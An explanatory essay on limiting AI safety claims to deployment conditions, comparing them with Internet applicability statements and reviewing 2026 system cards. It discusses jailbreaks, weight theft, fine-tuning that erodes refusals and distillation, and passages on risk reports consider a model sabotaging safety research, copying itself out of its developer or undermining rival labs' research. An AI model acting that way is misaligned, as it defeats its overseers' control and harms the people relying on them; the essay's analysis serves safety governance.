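# AI safety claims limited to stated deployment conditions, and whether they survive copying and fine-tuning

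## What it means to limit a safety claim to a deployment

Companies that release AI models usually publish an account of the risks, and this normally includes a safety claim. A safety claim is a statement that the model poses no more than a given level of a named risk, for example that it would not give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Such a claim often holds only under the conditions in which the developer tested the model, which are those of its own service, with filters on the questions and answers and rules about who may have an account. These conditions make up the claim's deployment scope.

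The conditions matter most when the developer suspects that the model could do the harmful thing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a company cannot claim that its model lacks the ability, only that users cannot use it while the safeguards work. Whether that claim holds depends a good deal on where the model is running and who is running it.

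### Weights, and what surrounds them

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and current models have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces good text, and afterwards they determine how it responds to any input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open release, defines weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. The software needed to run the file is fairly generic, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and train it further.

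Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but the hardware needed to run the largest ones limits who can use them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

Most people use a model through a hosted service, where their text travels to the developer's computers and an answer comes back. In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, Partnership on AI describes this kind of release as one that "does not provide direct possession of the model". The model is one part of the system the user deals with. The host may also put standing instructions in front of the user's text, screen inputs and outputs, check accounts, keep logs and ban people. The same weights can therefore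 pose a different risk in a different deployment. Tse and colleagues argue that a change in the deployment environment can significantly alter a model's risk profile even if its capabilities stay the same.

Safeguards divide along the same line. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, sort them into four kinds, according to how much control over the deployment each one needs:

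- limits on ability, where the developer removes dangerous material from the training data or trains the knowledge away afterwards ("unlearning");
- trained behaviour, chiefly the habit of refusing harmful requests;
- controls around the model, such as content filters or a second, trusted model that edits suspicious outputs;
- access rules, which let the provider shut out a user or withdraw the model altogether.

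Refusals and missing knowledge are trained-in safeguards, which are part of the weights and are copied with them. The host runs the surrounding safeguards, which are filters, monitoring, account checks and bans, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them.

In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, and others let you take it home and do what you like with it. In the second case, Cappos said, "those safeguards are gone". He is right about the filters and account checks, but the model still has its trained-in refusals unless the new owner removes them. How hard that is has to be tested by experiment, and depends on the model's tamper resistance, meaning the degree to which trained-in safeguards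 survive deliberate changes to the weights.

Developers usually base a safety claim on several safeguards. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of one does less damage. A claim based on this strategy depends on all of these safeguards, but a copy of the model's weights carries only those built in during training.

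### Where scope statements come from

A developer can state the limits of a safety claim in several kinds of document. Release notes accompany a new version and briefly list what has changed. A system card is longer and reports the developer's tests, the safeguards, the remaining risks and the decision to release. The model card is an older, related document.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They were worried about accuracy and fairness. Commercial face-recognition systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no document that would have warned them. The record would include a section on intended use, listing the primary intended uses, the primary intended users, and the out-of-scope uses. They modelled the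 out-of-scope field on warning labels for food and toys and on disclaimers in electronics datasheets. One sample entry reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one).

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives two example cards. The card for a smile detector allows its use for cartoon effects and for describing photographs to blind people. It rules out emotion detection because the people who labelled the training pictures judged faces, not feelings. The card for a classifier of toxic comments rules out fully automated moderation. Both cards set the limit where the model stops working well.

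A safety claim about a dangerous ability has a different kind of boundary, because the danger is that the model may work perfectly well outside it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest extra training on pictures of older men to improve the smile detector. But when a developer has trained a model to refuse certain requests, further training by a stranger is one of the main things that could undo that work.

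Developers adopted the model-card fields anyway. OpenAI's card for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, said the company did not support uses that require the generated text to be true. Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, still quotes this statement. Its page for a larger version of GPT-2 also lists AI researchers and practitioners as the primary intended users. Since anyone could download GPT-2's weights, these statements were advice, with no mechanism to enforce them.

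*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) contains a template with the same three fields, though its out-of-scope field now covers potential misuse as well as misapplication. *Building Trust* (2024) argues that "intended use" covers who may use a model and for what, but not how. It proposes another field, "Scope", for known problems that the producer does not intend to fix or cannot fix. Its example is a model with no protections, for which attacks through the prompt are out of scope. Scope in this sense limits the producer's responsibility, which is different from limiting what the producer has shown to be safe. Engineers who write Internet standards use a more exact document, the applicability statement, which sets out how and under what circumstances a technical specification may be applied.

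### From staged release to structured access

The history of enforced limits, like that of written ones, begins with GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full model for fear of malicious use. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI then released four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February 2019 up to 1.5 billion, and looked for misuse between releases. Delay was the only control, because OpenAI could not withdraw a model after releasing it.

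Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, classed this as "selective disclosure" and proposed instead that developers let people use a model without giving them the file. This is possible because a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. His early example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered to approved users through its own interface. Here, this practice is called restricted access, meaning that the developer offers a model, or a less guarded configuration of it, only to selected users and keeps the weights.

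Shevlane paired "use controls", which govern who may do what with the system, with controls on modification and reproduction. He included the second set because use controls alone would not stop a user from altering the system or rebuilding it without the rules.

### One claim and its four conditions

An invented example will serve from here on. Suppose that a developer publishes this sentence about a model M and a dangerous task X:

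> Model M gives approved users no meaningful help with task X when it runs in the hosted service with its filters on and has had no further training.

"Meaningful" needs a baseline, and the natural one is what the same person could do with textbooks, a search engine and other available models. The rest of the sentence contains four conditions, two of them in the words "hosted service".

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail |
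|---|---|---|
| Configuration | M runs in the developer's service with the filters on | An engineer switches a filter off for one product and nobody notices |
| Users | Only people whom the developer has approved can reach M | A stranger logs in with an approved user's stolen password |
| Custody of the weights | The developer holds the only copies of the file | An intruder or an employee copies the file and passes it on |
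| No further training | M's weights are the ones that the developer tested | A customer trains M on new data and its refusals weaken |

These failures are all plausible. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days. The customer in the last row may mean no harm, since training on benign and commonly used datasets can erode a model's safeguards, according to Tse and colleagues. Training a finished model further on new data is called fine-tuning, and customers can often do it through the developer's own service without holding the weights.

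Custody is the most important condition because the conditions on configuration and users depend on it. If either the filter or the account checks fail, the other still works. But if custody fails, the new holder decides whether to run a filter and whom to let in, and can also retrain the model.

The limits also differ in what happens by default. A limit is fail-closed if the model does not work outside the boundary until someone enables it, and fail-open if it works there until someone blocks it. The condition on users is roughly fail-closed, since a person without a login gets no answers. Custody is fail-open, because anyone who has an ordinary weights file can run it. Custody could be fail-closed in principle, since one of the protective methods Shevlane lists is training a model to perform well only when the user supplies a secret key.

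A safety claim limited to a deployment can be false even under its stated conditions. An approved user, with the filters on and the weights unchanged, may find a wording that gets real help with X out of M, which is called a jailbreak. The *International AI Safety Report* update put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they were given ten attempts. Evidence that a claim fails in this way should not count as evidence about what happens outside the stated conditions.

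### Three ways out of scope

M can get outside the sentence in three ways, and they leave the developer in quite different positions.

If someone else holds a copy of the weights, that copy lacks the safeguards that surrounded the deployed model but keeps the trained-in ones, at least at first. The developer cannot see what the holder does with the copy and cannot recall it. Partnership on AI notes that after an open release, the original developer is in effect unable to decommission the systems that others build, and the same applies after a theft.

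Someone can make a derivative model by training M further, merging it with another model or otherwise changing it. The derivative's trained-in safeguards may be weaker or absent. The filters and logs can still be in place if the customer used the developer's fine-tuning service, but if the customer modified a private copy, neither the trained-in safeguards nor the filters and logs are assured.

Or an unapproved person can use the original service. In that case, M is the model that the developer tested, and the filters are running, but the account check has failed. The developer can repair that by closing the account, though this doesn't undo any help the person has already received.

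Distillation fits none of these very well. Somebody collects M's outputs and trains a different model on them, and the new model acquires some of M's abilities. The weights stay with the developer, and the person may be an approved user. Strictly speaking, the claim about M does not cover the new model. But if the developer wanted to keep help with X from people who would misuse it, a second model that has acquired the ability matters about as much as a stolen copy of M.

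In all of these cases, the claim's wording differs from what its readers worry about. Read strictly, the developer's sentence says only that M gives no meaningful help with X if the four conditions hold. If a thief gets such help from a stolen copy, the claim doesn't apply, so the theft doesn't refute it. Yet a regulator or a neighbour who reads the sentence probably wants to know whether M will help anyone with X, and takes the conditions as a promise that they will continue to hold. On that reading, the theft does refute the claim. Some models might also pass the same test outside the service because they never had the ability to help with X, in which case the conditions were unnecessary. Only evidence about M outside the claim's scope can show whether its safety depends on the conditions.

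## How technical standards state where a specification applies

The sentence about model M names four conditions but leaves out how well the developer has tested each one, whether the claim could hold without it, and what happens if it fails. Writers of engineering standards have dealt with similar questions for decades. They too describe things that work in one setting and may cause problems in another, and they have little control over who installs them.

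### The Internet's rule on scope

Computers on the Internet exchange data using protocols, which are agreed sets of rules. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open standards organisation, writes many of them and publishes them in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), which engineers usually call RFC 2026, set out the procedure for making a standard.

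Bradner distinguishes technical specifications from applicability statements. A technical specification describes a protocol, service, procedure, convention or format. It must include a statement of its scope and the general intent for its use, which Bradner calls the "domain of applicability", and if the protocol only makes sense in one context, the writers must say so. Rules about who has to use the protocol on the Internet belong in a separate applicability statement, which may cover several specifications that together support a particular Internet capability.

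An applicability statement must identify the relevant specifications and how to combine them. It may also specify values for their settings or name optional functions that an implementer must include. Some statements cover only one class of equipment, such as Internet routers or terminal servers. The broadest kind is a full list of requirements for a class of systems, such as all Internet hosts.

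A specification and its applicability statement don't always need separate documents. In *The Internet Standards Process*, a draft revision of the 1996 text, Salz and Bradner (2026) give the example of a specification written only for mail servers, where separating the two would serve no purpose. But if a specification is likely to apply in more than one domain, they want it to be modular, so that several applicability statements can draw on it.

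A model's weights are usually in that second position. A developer may run the same file in a public chat service, with fewer safeguards for a few researchers, and on a business partner's computers. By Salz and Bradner's reasoning, each deployment would need its own applicability statement, even if one system card covered them all.

### Requirement levels and maturity

An applicability statement must give a requirement level to every specification it refers to. There are five.

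| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Required | An implementer must include it to meet even the minimum | IP and ICMP, two basic protocols, on all systems that use the TCP/IP family |
| Recommended | The minimum does not include it, but experience or technical opinion favours it, and vendors should omit it only for a special reason | Telnet, on systems that would benefit from remote access |
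| Elective | Vendors and users may decide for themselves whether they need it | A management database for DECnet, on networks that run DECnet |
| Limited use | It suits only limited or unique circumstances | An experimental protocol, for people taking part in the experiment |
| Not recommended | It is unsuitable for general use | A specification with limited functions, a specialised nature or only historic status |

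The last two levels are for specifications that never entered the standards track or that the IETF has retired from it.

Levels can go out of date. Telnet sends passwords unencrypted, and most administrators replaced it long ago, yet Salz and Bradner's draft of May 2026 still uses it to illustrate "recommended". A developer who graded a model's safeguards this way would have to date the grades and revisit them.

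Bradner adds a rule about maturity, which is the stage that a document has reached on the standards track. An applicability statement may not be more mature than any standards-track specification on which it relies. If it relies on n specifications with maturity levels m₁ to mₙ, then

maturity of the statement ≤ min(m₁, …, mₙ).

In 1996 the IETF's levels were, from lowest to highest, Proposed Standard, Draft Standard and Internet Standard. A statement that relied on a Draft Standard could itself be a Proposed or Draft Standard, but not an Internet Standard. The IETF has since dropped the Draft Standard level. According to Salz and Bradner, a Proposed Standard is stable and well reviewed but usually needs no record of use, while an Internet Standard needs significant implementation and successful operational experience.

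The same reasoning would be useful for safety claims. Suppose M's filters have run for two years and withstood repeated attacks by hired testers, but the developer introduced its account checks only last month. If the claim depends on both, the developer should present it as no better established than the account checks. Reporting only the filters' record would make the claim look better established than it is.

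The rule fits less well where any one of several safeguards would be enough. If the filters alone would stop help with X, a new and untested account check doesn't weaken the claim. Bradner's levels have no way to express "at least one of these", so a developer that relies on defence-in-depth would have to add one.

Salz and Bradner also allow the IETF to publish a Proposed Standard with known limitations if the document states them clearly and prominently, for instance in the abstract or introduction. A system card would do the equivalent by describing a known way around the filters, at least in general terms, next to the claim that depends on them.

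The revision would leave the rules on scope almost unchanged, apart from dropping two examples, but it does not seem to have replaced the 1996 text yet. The IETF's status page, *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, listed version 11, dated 1 July 2026, as in last call, the working group's final round of comments. The group went through the changes again on 23 July, according to the IETF (2026) minutes. No subject line on the group's mailing list announced approval or publication between then and 17 September.

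### The warning about limited domains

Some protocols are meant for only one part of the Internet. Carpenter and Liu (2020) call such a part a limited domain in *Limited Domains and Internet Protocols* (RFC 8799). Their examples include home networks, data centres and the network inside a vehicle. A limited domain has its own technical requirements, and engineers can use protocols inside it that would fail or be unsafe across the open Internet.

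Carpenter and Liu defend protocols intended for limited use. They complain that whenever somebody proposes a new protocol, others ask how it will work across the open Internet, and they think this is sometimes the wrong question. They still concede the critics' main objection, that a protocol intended for limited use will very probably end up in use elsewhere, and call it "undoubtedly true". They conclude that limited use is "not an excuse for bad design or poor security", and add that it can make the security design harder because the designer must allow for a boundary and for different levels of trust on each side.

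They also explain how boundaries fail. Network operators mostly create a limited domain by configuring routers and firewalls at its edge. This is error-prone, and a few mistakes combined with a router's default behaviour can let traffic escape. Leaks are especially likely if the traffic looks normal to the edge routers, which will then forward it like any other traffic.

A limit can also fail because nobody defined it properly. The designers of IPv6, the current version of the Internet Protocol, once included addresses that were valid only within a "site". Engineers later withdrew them, and Carpenter and Liu quote the reason as "the fuzzy nature of the site concept". "Hosted service" could be just as fuzzy. If another company runs M on its own computers under contract, the sentence about M doesn't make clear whether that is still the hosted service the developer tested.

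The opposite mistake is to state no limit where one exists. The designers of RSVP, a protocol for reserving network capacity, defined it as if it could work over the whole Internet. Many years of experience showed that the service built on it succeeds only inside a limited domain with suitable equipment.

Carpenter and Liu propose that each machine be able to verify whether it belongs to the domain, whether another machine belongs, and which machines face the outside, rather than relying on a boundary drawn on a network map. The domain would have an identity based on a cryptographic key, and machines would enrol securely and could later withdraw. They write that without cryptographic protection, a domain "cannot be reliably protected from attack". If a protocol's specification makes it invalid outside the domain, the machines at the edge must also drop every packet that uses it.

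An ordinary weights file contains no such check. Training a model to require a secret key, one of the methods Shevlane lists, would be an attempt to build one into the weights.

RFC 8799 has less authority than its place in the RFC series might suggest. Carpenter and Liu discussed it within the IETF but published it as an independent submission, and they state that it is not the product of IETF consensus. Still, its argument about human error doesn't depend much on that authority, and it comes from people who would like limited domains to succeed.

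### Fail-open and fail-closed

*Safe(r) Limited Domains* (Kumari, Alston and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to design against leaks. It classifies protocols by what happens if an operator does nothing.

MPLS, which moves packets across a network using short labels, is an example of a fail-closed protocol. It cannot cross an interface (a router's connection to a link) until the operator enables it there. If the operator forgets about an interface, no MPLS traffic can enter or leave through it.

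SRv6 does a related job by putting routing instructions into IPv6 packets, and Kumari and colleagues class it as fail-open. Routers already forward IPv6, so SRv6 traffic can leave the network, and traffic from outside can enter, through any interface the operator forgets to filter in that direction.

The difference comes from the EtherType, a 16-bit field in the Ethernet frame, the wrapper in which data crosses a local link. The EtherType identifies the protocol inside the frame, and MPLS has its own. If the operator has not enabled MPLS on an interface, the hardware drops MPLS frames before they reach the rest of the machine. Kumari and colleagues suggest giving other limited-domain protocols their own EtherTypes too. However, 16 bits allow only 65,536 values, and the body that assigns them normally waits until the IETF's leadership has approved the specification. The method also works only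 for protocols that carry traffic at a low level, and others may need cryptography.

Kumari and colleagues consider fail-open protocols inherently riskier because they depend on perfect filters on every boundary interface. An engineer may remove a filter to look for a fault and forget to restore it, and some equipment can hold only a limited number of filters. If a network has n boundary interfaces, and each filter independently has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of at least one gap is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 interfaces and a 1% chance of error on each, that is about 63%. Real errors are not independent, since one bad template can spoil every filter, but the operator of a large network can't count on every filter being correct.

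A developer that offers M through many products has the same difficulty if engineers must remember to attach the filters to each one. It could make this condition fail-closed by building the service so that every request to M must pass through the filters and the service returns nothing if a filter crashes. An engineer could then bypass the filters only by deliberately opening a second route.

Whether the condition on further training is fail-closed or fail-open depends on who holds M. In the developer's own service it is fail-closed, because customers cannot train M until the developer offers them a way to do it, but for a private copy it is fail-open, because the holder can train M without the developer. Among the trained-in safeguards, removing dangerous material from the training data comes closest to a fail-closed limit, because the holder of a copy has to supply the missing knowledge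 before the model can use it.

Kumari and colleagues also object that fail-open protocols impose work on outsiders. Networks unconnected to the limited domain may have to install filters in case its traffic reaches them. A leaked model likewise shifts the burden to people who must guard against task X but had no say in how the developer stored the model's weights.

*Safe(r) Limited Domains* is an individual draft, not an agreed standard. In the January 2024 version, the security considerations section contains only a note that it still has to be written. But the distinction is easy to apply, whether or not the IETF adopts the proposal.

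### Precedents outside networking

A certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, covers a particular version of a product in its evaluated configuration, meaning the components, settings and surroundings that the laboratory examined. An administrator who sets the product up differently can't rely on the certificate. In 1995 the US government gave Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 a C2 security rating under its earlier "Orange Book" criteria, reportedly for a machine with no network connection. Even if the rating was accurate, it gave little assurance to a buyer who wanted to put the machine on a network.

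Makers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the driving system is designed to work, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. The vehicle can monitor many of these conditions as it drives. If fog takes it outside its domain, a system designed to work without a human driver should bring the vehicle to a safe stop. By contrast, M cannot reliably detect that it is running on stolen hardware, or stop if it is.

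In the United States, a medical device's indications for use name the condition it diagnoses or treats and the patients it is for. The regulator reviews the maker's evidence for these uses, at least for riskier devices. Doctors may still use the device outside its indications, so the limit restricts the maker's claims more than it restricts medical practice. Some AI laws also require developers to state an intended use.

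A company that wants certification under ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, has to write a "Statement of Applicability", which lists security controls with the company's reasons for including or excluding each one. The name causes confusion because it sounds like a statement of where a specification applies. An AI developer could write an excellent Statement of Applicability without saying where its model is safe.

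### A model applicability statement

Applying the Internet format to a safety claim is a proposal, and every detail in this example is invented. For model M and task X, a developer might publish the following:

1. Claim: M gives approved users no meaningful help with task X, compared with what the same people could do using textbooks, a search engine and other available models.
2. Subject: The claim covers version 1.0 of M's weights, which an auditor can identify by the digital fingerprint printed here. It does not cover a fine-tuned, merged or otherwise modified version, or another model trained on M's outputs.
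3. Required: M runs only on computers that the developer operates. Every request and answer passes through version 2 of the filters, including those from internal tools. The developer has checked each user's identity and purpose. The developer holds the only copies of the weights. The claim needs all of these conditions.
4. Recommended: Customers should use two-step login and report suspicious requests within a day. The claim does not depend on either.
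5. Elective: Customers may add filters of their own.
6. Limited use: Twenty named researchers may test M with the output filter off. Clause 1 does not apply to that configuration.
7. Not recommended: Version 1 of the filters misses requests in several languages. Clause 1 does not apply to products that still use it.
8. Evidence: Outside testers attacked the filters for six weeks. The account checks are a month old, and only the developer's staff have tested them. The claim is therefore provisional.
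9. Failure: If a filter stops responding, the service returns no answer. A copied weights file will run without the developer's permission.
10. Outside the scope: The developer's tests could not rule out that M without its filters gives meaningful help with X. Readers should not extend the claim to stolen or modified copies.
11. Withdrawal: The developer will withdraw this statement within a day of learning that a condition in clause 3 has failed, and will publish the reason.

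The original sentence left out most of this, though the claim is the same. The levels mean something slightly different here. Bradner grades specifications for people deciding what to build, while here "required" means that the claim no longer holds if the condition isn't met. So if a developer lists a dozen safeguards, outsiders can simply ask which ones it would have to lose before it withdrew the claim.

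Clauses 10 and 11 are for the regulator or neighbour who would otherwise take the conditions as a promise. Clause 10 states that the developer can offer no assurance about a stolen copy, and clause 11 commits the developer to report any condition that fails. A developer might reasonably object that thieves could also learn from clause 10 which model is worth stealing. It could give the details of its tests to a regulator in confidence and publish only the clause's second sentence. But if it left the clause out, readers might assume that M was harmless everywhere.

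Clause 11 also has a problem that redrafting can't fix. The developer can withdraw the statement only when it knows that a condition has failed, and a competent thief will try to copy the weights unnoticed. Until the developer discovers the theft, it will keep publishing a statement whose conditions no longer hold.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Internet standards work partly because most people want to follow them. If a manufacturer ignores a required protocol, its equipment can't exchange data with everyone else's, and its customers complain. Carpenter and Liu worry about leaks that come largely from human error, although they also plan for attackers. But a thief who takes M's weights may want them for exactly the use the developer has excluded, and wording the exclusion more clearly won't change that.

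A leak of model weights also does longer-lasting damage than a leak of SRv6 traffic. When SRv6 traffic escapes, the operator can restore the filter and the next network can drop the packets, but neither remedy works for a weights file. A boundary that holds 99.9% of the time may be good enough for many networks, but a single leak permanently ends a condition that depends on keeping custody of the weights.

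Under Bradner's procedure, a specification goes through public comment, and several independent parties must implement and test it before it can become an Internet Standard. A steering group approves each step, and people who disagree can appeal. No standards body reviews system cards in this way. The developer writes the scope, runs or commissions most of the tests, and decides whether they support the claim. Following the format of an applicability statement would therefore not ensure that a system card is accurate.

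The comparison works best for the conditions on configuration and users, where many of the likely failures are mistakes by people who meant to comply. Fail-closed design and a precise list of what the claim requires both help with those mistakes. Custody is more like guarding a secret than running a network. For custody, the useful part of the standards literature is Carpenter and Liu's warning that things built for limited use end up being used elsewhere, which gives a developer good reason to find out what M would do under a stranger's control before anyone takes it.

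## What system cards and release notes say about scope

The system cards that AI companies published in 2026 contain much of the information that M's eleven clauses would, but readers have to gather it from summaries, footnotes, separate risk reports and launch announcements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most useful example. In June it released the same weights under two names, with different safeguards and users, so it had to separate findings about the model from findings about one way of running it.

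### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to offer it to the public. The model's *System Card* (2026) gives its hacking ability as the main reason. Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, which would help both people who fix such flaws and people who use them to attack. Anthropic gave access only to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, under terms that limited use of the model to cybersecurity.

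Anthropic adds in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In this card, Anthropic uses it to assess threats from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and covers hacking in a separate section. The policy therefore did not prevent Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview to everyone. Anthropic limited who could use the model based on a judgement about that model alone, and remained free to revise the decision.

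The same card makes two claims about biological and chemical weapons, with different scopes. For known weapons, Anthropic puts the catastrophic risk at "very low but not negligible" because of its safeguards, which include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen conversations), access controls and security against theft of the weights. That claim depends on how the model is configured, who can use it and who holds the weights. For novel weapons, Anthropic writes, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk would stay low even if it released the model generally, because Mythos Preview was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at judging which ideas were worth pursuing.

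The claim about novel weapons therefore doesn't need the condition on users, and it rests more on the model's inability than on any filter. But Anthropic makes the claim only for general release, which for its models means access to a hosted service, so it doesn't cover copies held by others.

Anthropic also states the baseline it used to measure help with weapons, which was what people could do with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker. The baseline in M's sentence included other current models, which would make the same model look less dangerous.

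Mythos Preview had few users, which affected what Anthropic examined. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether the model might do serious harm on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. It considers six routes to such harm and leaves out any that depend on use by outsiders, because the model had no general release. For the same reason, the system card moves tests of ordinary conversation, such as those on users' wellbeing, to an appendix.

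It is reasonable to test a model most where it will be used. But this makes the risk estimate depend on the condition on who uses the model, in places where readers may not expect it. That condition did not hold perfectly, since some people used Mythos Preview without authorisation.

### One model in two configurations

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that flag requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, or distillation. When a request is flagged in the Claude apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's main programming interface, the request fails unless the customer has arranged for Opus 4.8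 to answer.

Some of the card's findings concern the weights, and others are true only of Fable 5.

| Finding | What Anthropic tested | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| The model may significantly help people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical weapons | Mainly an earlier version without harmlessness safeguards | The weights |
| The model falls short of replacing scarce experts in the development of novel weapons, but is near the border | The earlier version and the final Mythos 5 | The weights |
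| The model is the strongest at hacking that Anthropic has evaluated | Mythos 5 with safeguards off | The weights |
| Breaking the hacking safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible | Attacks on the safeguards | Fable 5 |
| The model gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 | Whether the classifiers fired during hacking tests | Fable 5 |

The last finding, that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 at hacking tasks, is an inference. Anthropic publishes no separate hacking scores for Fable 5. It bases the conclusion on Fable 5's classifiers, which fired consistently in all its hacking tests, and on the fact that a flagged request normally goes to Opus 4.8. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and counts how many of 16 steps towards a working attack it completes. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 steps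 and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 of a possible 300 turns.

In its launch post, Anthropic reports that a version of Fable 5 that blocks flagged requests outright made no progress on the hacking tests, but nobody tried to get around the safeguards in those tests. A public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak (a method that works across many requests) in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first round. The evidence that Fable 5 adds nothing to Opus 4.8 is therefore very good for people who make direct requests, but less complete for people who keep trying to get around the safeguards.

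In its weapons evaluations, Anthropic ran most of its human tests on an earlier version of the model without harmlessness safeguards. It did not compare that version directly with the final one, but expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities. This leaves a gap if the safety claim is about one specific set of weights. But it also makes the tests closer to what would happen if someone stole the model, since a thief would want to remove its refusals too.

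The strongest single result came from the final Mythos 5. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and asked them to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. The teams had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic still placed the model below its threshold for novel weapons, mainly because it produced few new ideas and showed poor strategic judgement, but said the decision was much less clear than for earlier models.

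### What the June card tells readers about theft

Anthropic writes that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It does not think that such states are making this a priority, or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market.

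This is close to clause 10 of M's statement, which warned readers not to extend the claim to stolen copies. It is also more candid than a list of security measures, because Anthropic admits that the model without safeguards could seriously help well-resourced attackers and that the company's security might not stop them.

Even so, Anthropic concludes that the catastrophic risk from novel weapons is low, though higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. This conclusion covers the model's "development and deployment". Unlike M's sentence, which leaves theft outside its scope, Anthropic's estimate seems to include the possibility of theft, and to be low partly because Anthropic thinks a determined attempt is unlikely. If a government did make stealing Mythos 5 a priority, the estimate would be out of date even if the model and its filters had not changed.

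Anthropic discusses theft of the model but does not go into what a thief could do by training it further. It says more about distillation. The launch post warns that copying Fable 5's abilities through its outputs could spread them to models released without suitable safeguards, so one of the classifiers looks for such attempts.

The names of the two configurations don't specify exactly which safeguards are running. According to the launch post, Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 with the hacking safeguards lifted, while selected biologists will soon get it with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted. Elsewhere the same post describes the biologists' version as Fable 5 without its biology safeguards and with its hacking safeguards still in place. The hacking tests used Mythos 5 with every safeguard off. An outsider who wants to know whether a finding covers a particular customer therefore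 has to ask which safeguards are running for that customer.

"Hosted service" also covers a little more than the term suggests. Anthropic requires all traffic to models of this class to be retained for 30 days, on its own service and on third-party ones, so that it can investigate attacks that span many requests. This requirement is a condition on how a business partner may offer the model, which is the kind of condition M's sentence left vague.

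### The argument from "limited deployments"

Anthropic's April analysis of misalignment excluded outside users. Fable 5 was open to everyone, so the June analysis had to include them. The June card adds two routes to harm: the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments.

Under the heading "Limited deployments", Anthropic argues that the danger at other developers is smaller than it might seem. It places most of the risk at companies that build frontier models, because sabotage of their research could do the most damage later. Anthropic's terms of service forbid third parties to use its tools to build such models, and Fable 5's classifiers make the model less useful for that work. Anthropic calls this a moderate mitigating factor.

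The terms of service support the argument only where customers obey them. Anthropic recognises this elsewhere in the card, where it says classifiers are needed because some actors are willing to break the terms. The argument therefore depends mostly on the classifiers, which are narrow by design. They target work such as building training pipelines and designing AI chips, and Anthropic says they should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. A rival could therefore still use Fable 5 for much everyday programming, where a misaligned model might also do damage.

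Anthropic also thinks the model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to sabotage anything, and it expects the rival's staff would probably notice a clumsy attempt. But it rates outside monitoring as only a weak mitigating factor, because it can see much less of what happens at other organisations than at its own. Its evidence that the model would behave the same way when working for a rival comes from "a few very lightweight assessments".

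A claim about Fable 5 as a product covers two models, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, and the classifiers that choose which one answers. In the launch post, Anthropic reasons that Fable 5 will be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. Anthropic is more careful in the system card, where it treats Fable 5's behaviour as a mixture of both models' behaviour.

None of this applies to a company running a stolen copy, which would face neither the terms of service nor the classifiers.

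### How the claims changed after release

By 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic had changed one of Fable 5's safeguards and revised the card to match. According to the changelog, requests about developing frontier models now go to an Opus model, as flagged requests about hacking already did. A commenter in an online discussion of the *System Card* preserved part of the first version, in which Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness for requests about frontier model development and that, unlike the other safeguards, this one would "not be visible to the user".

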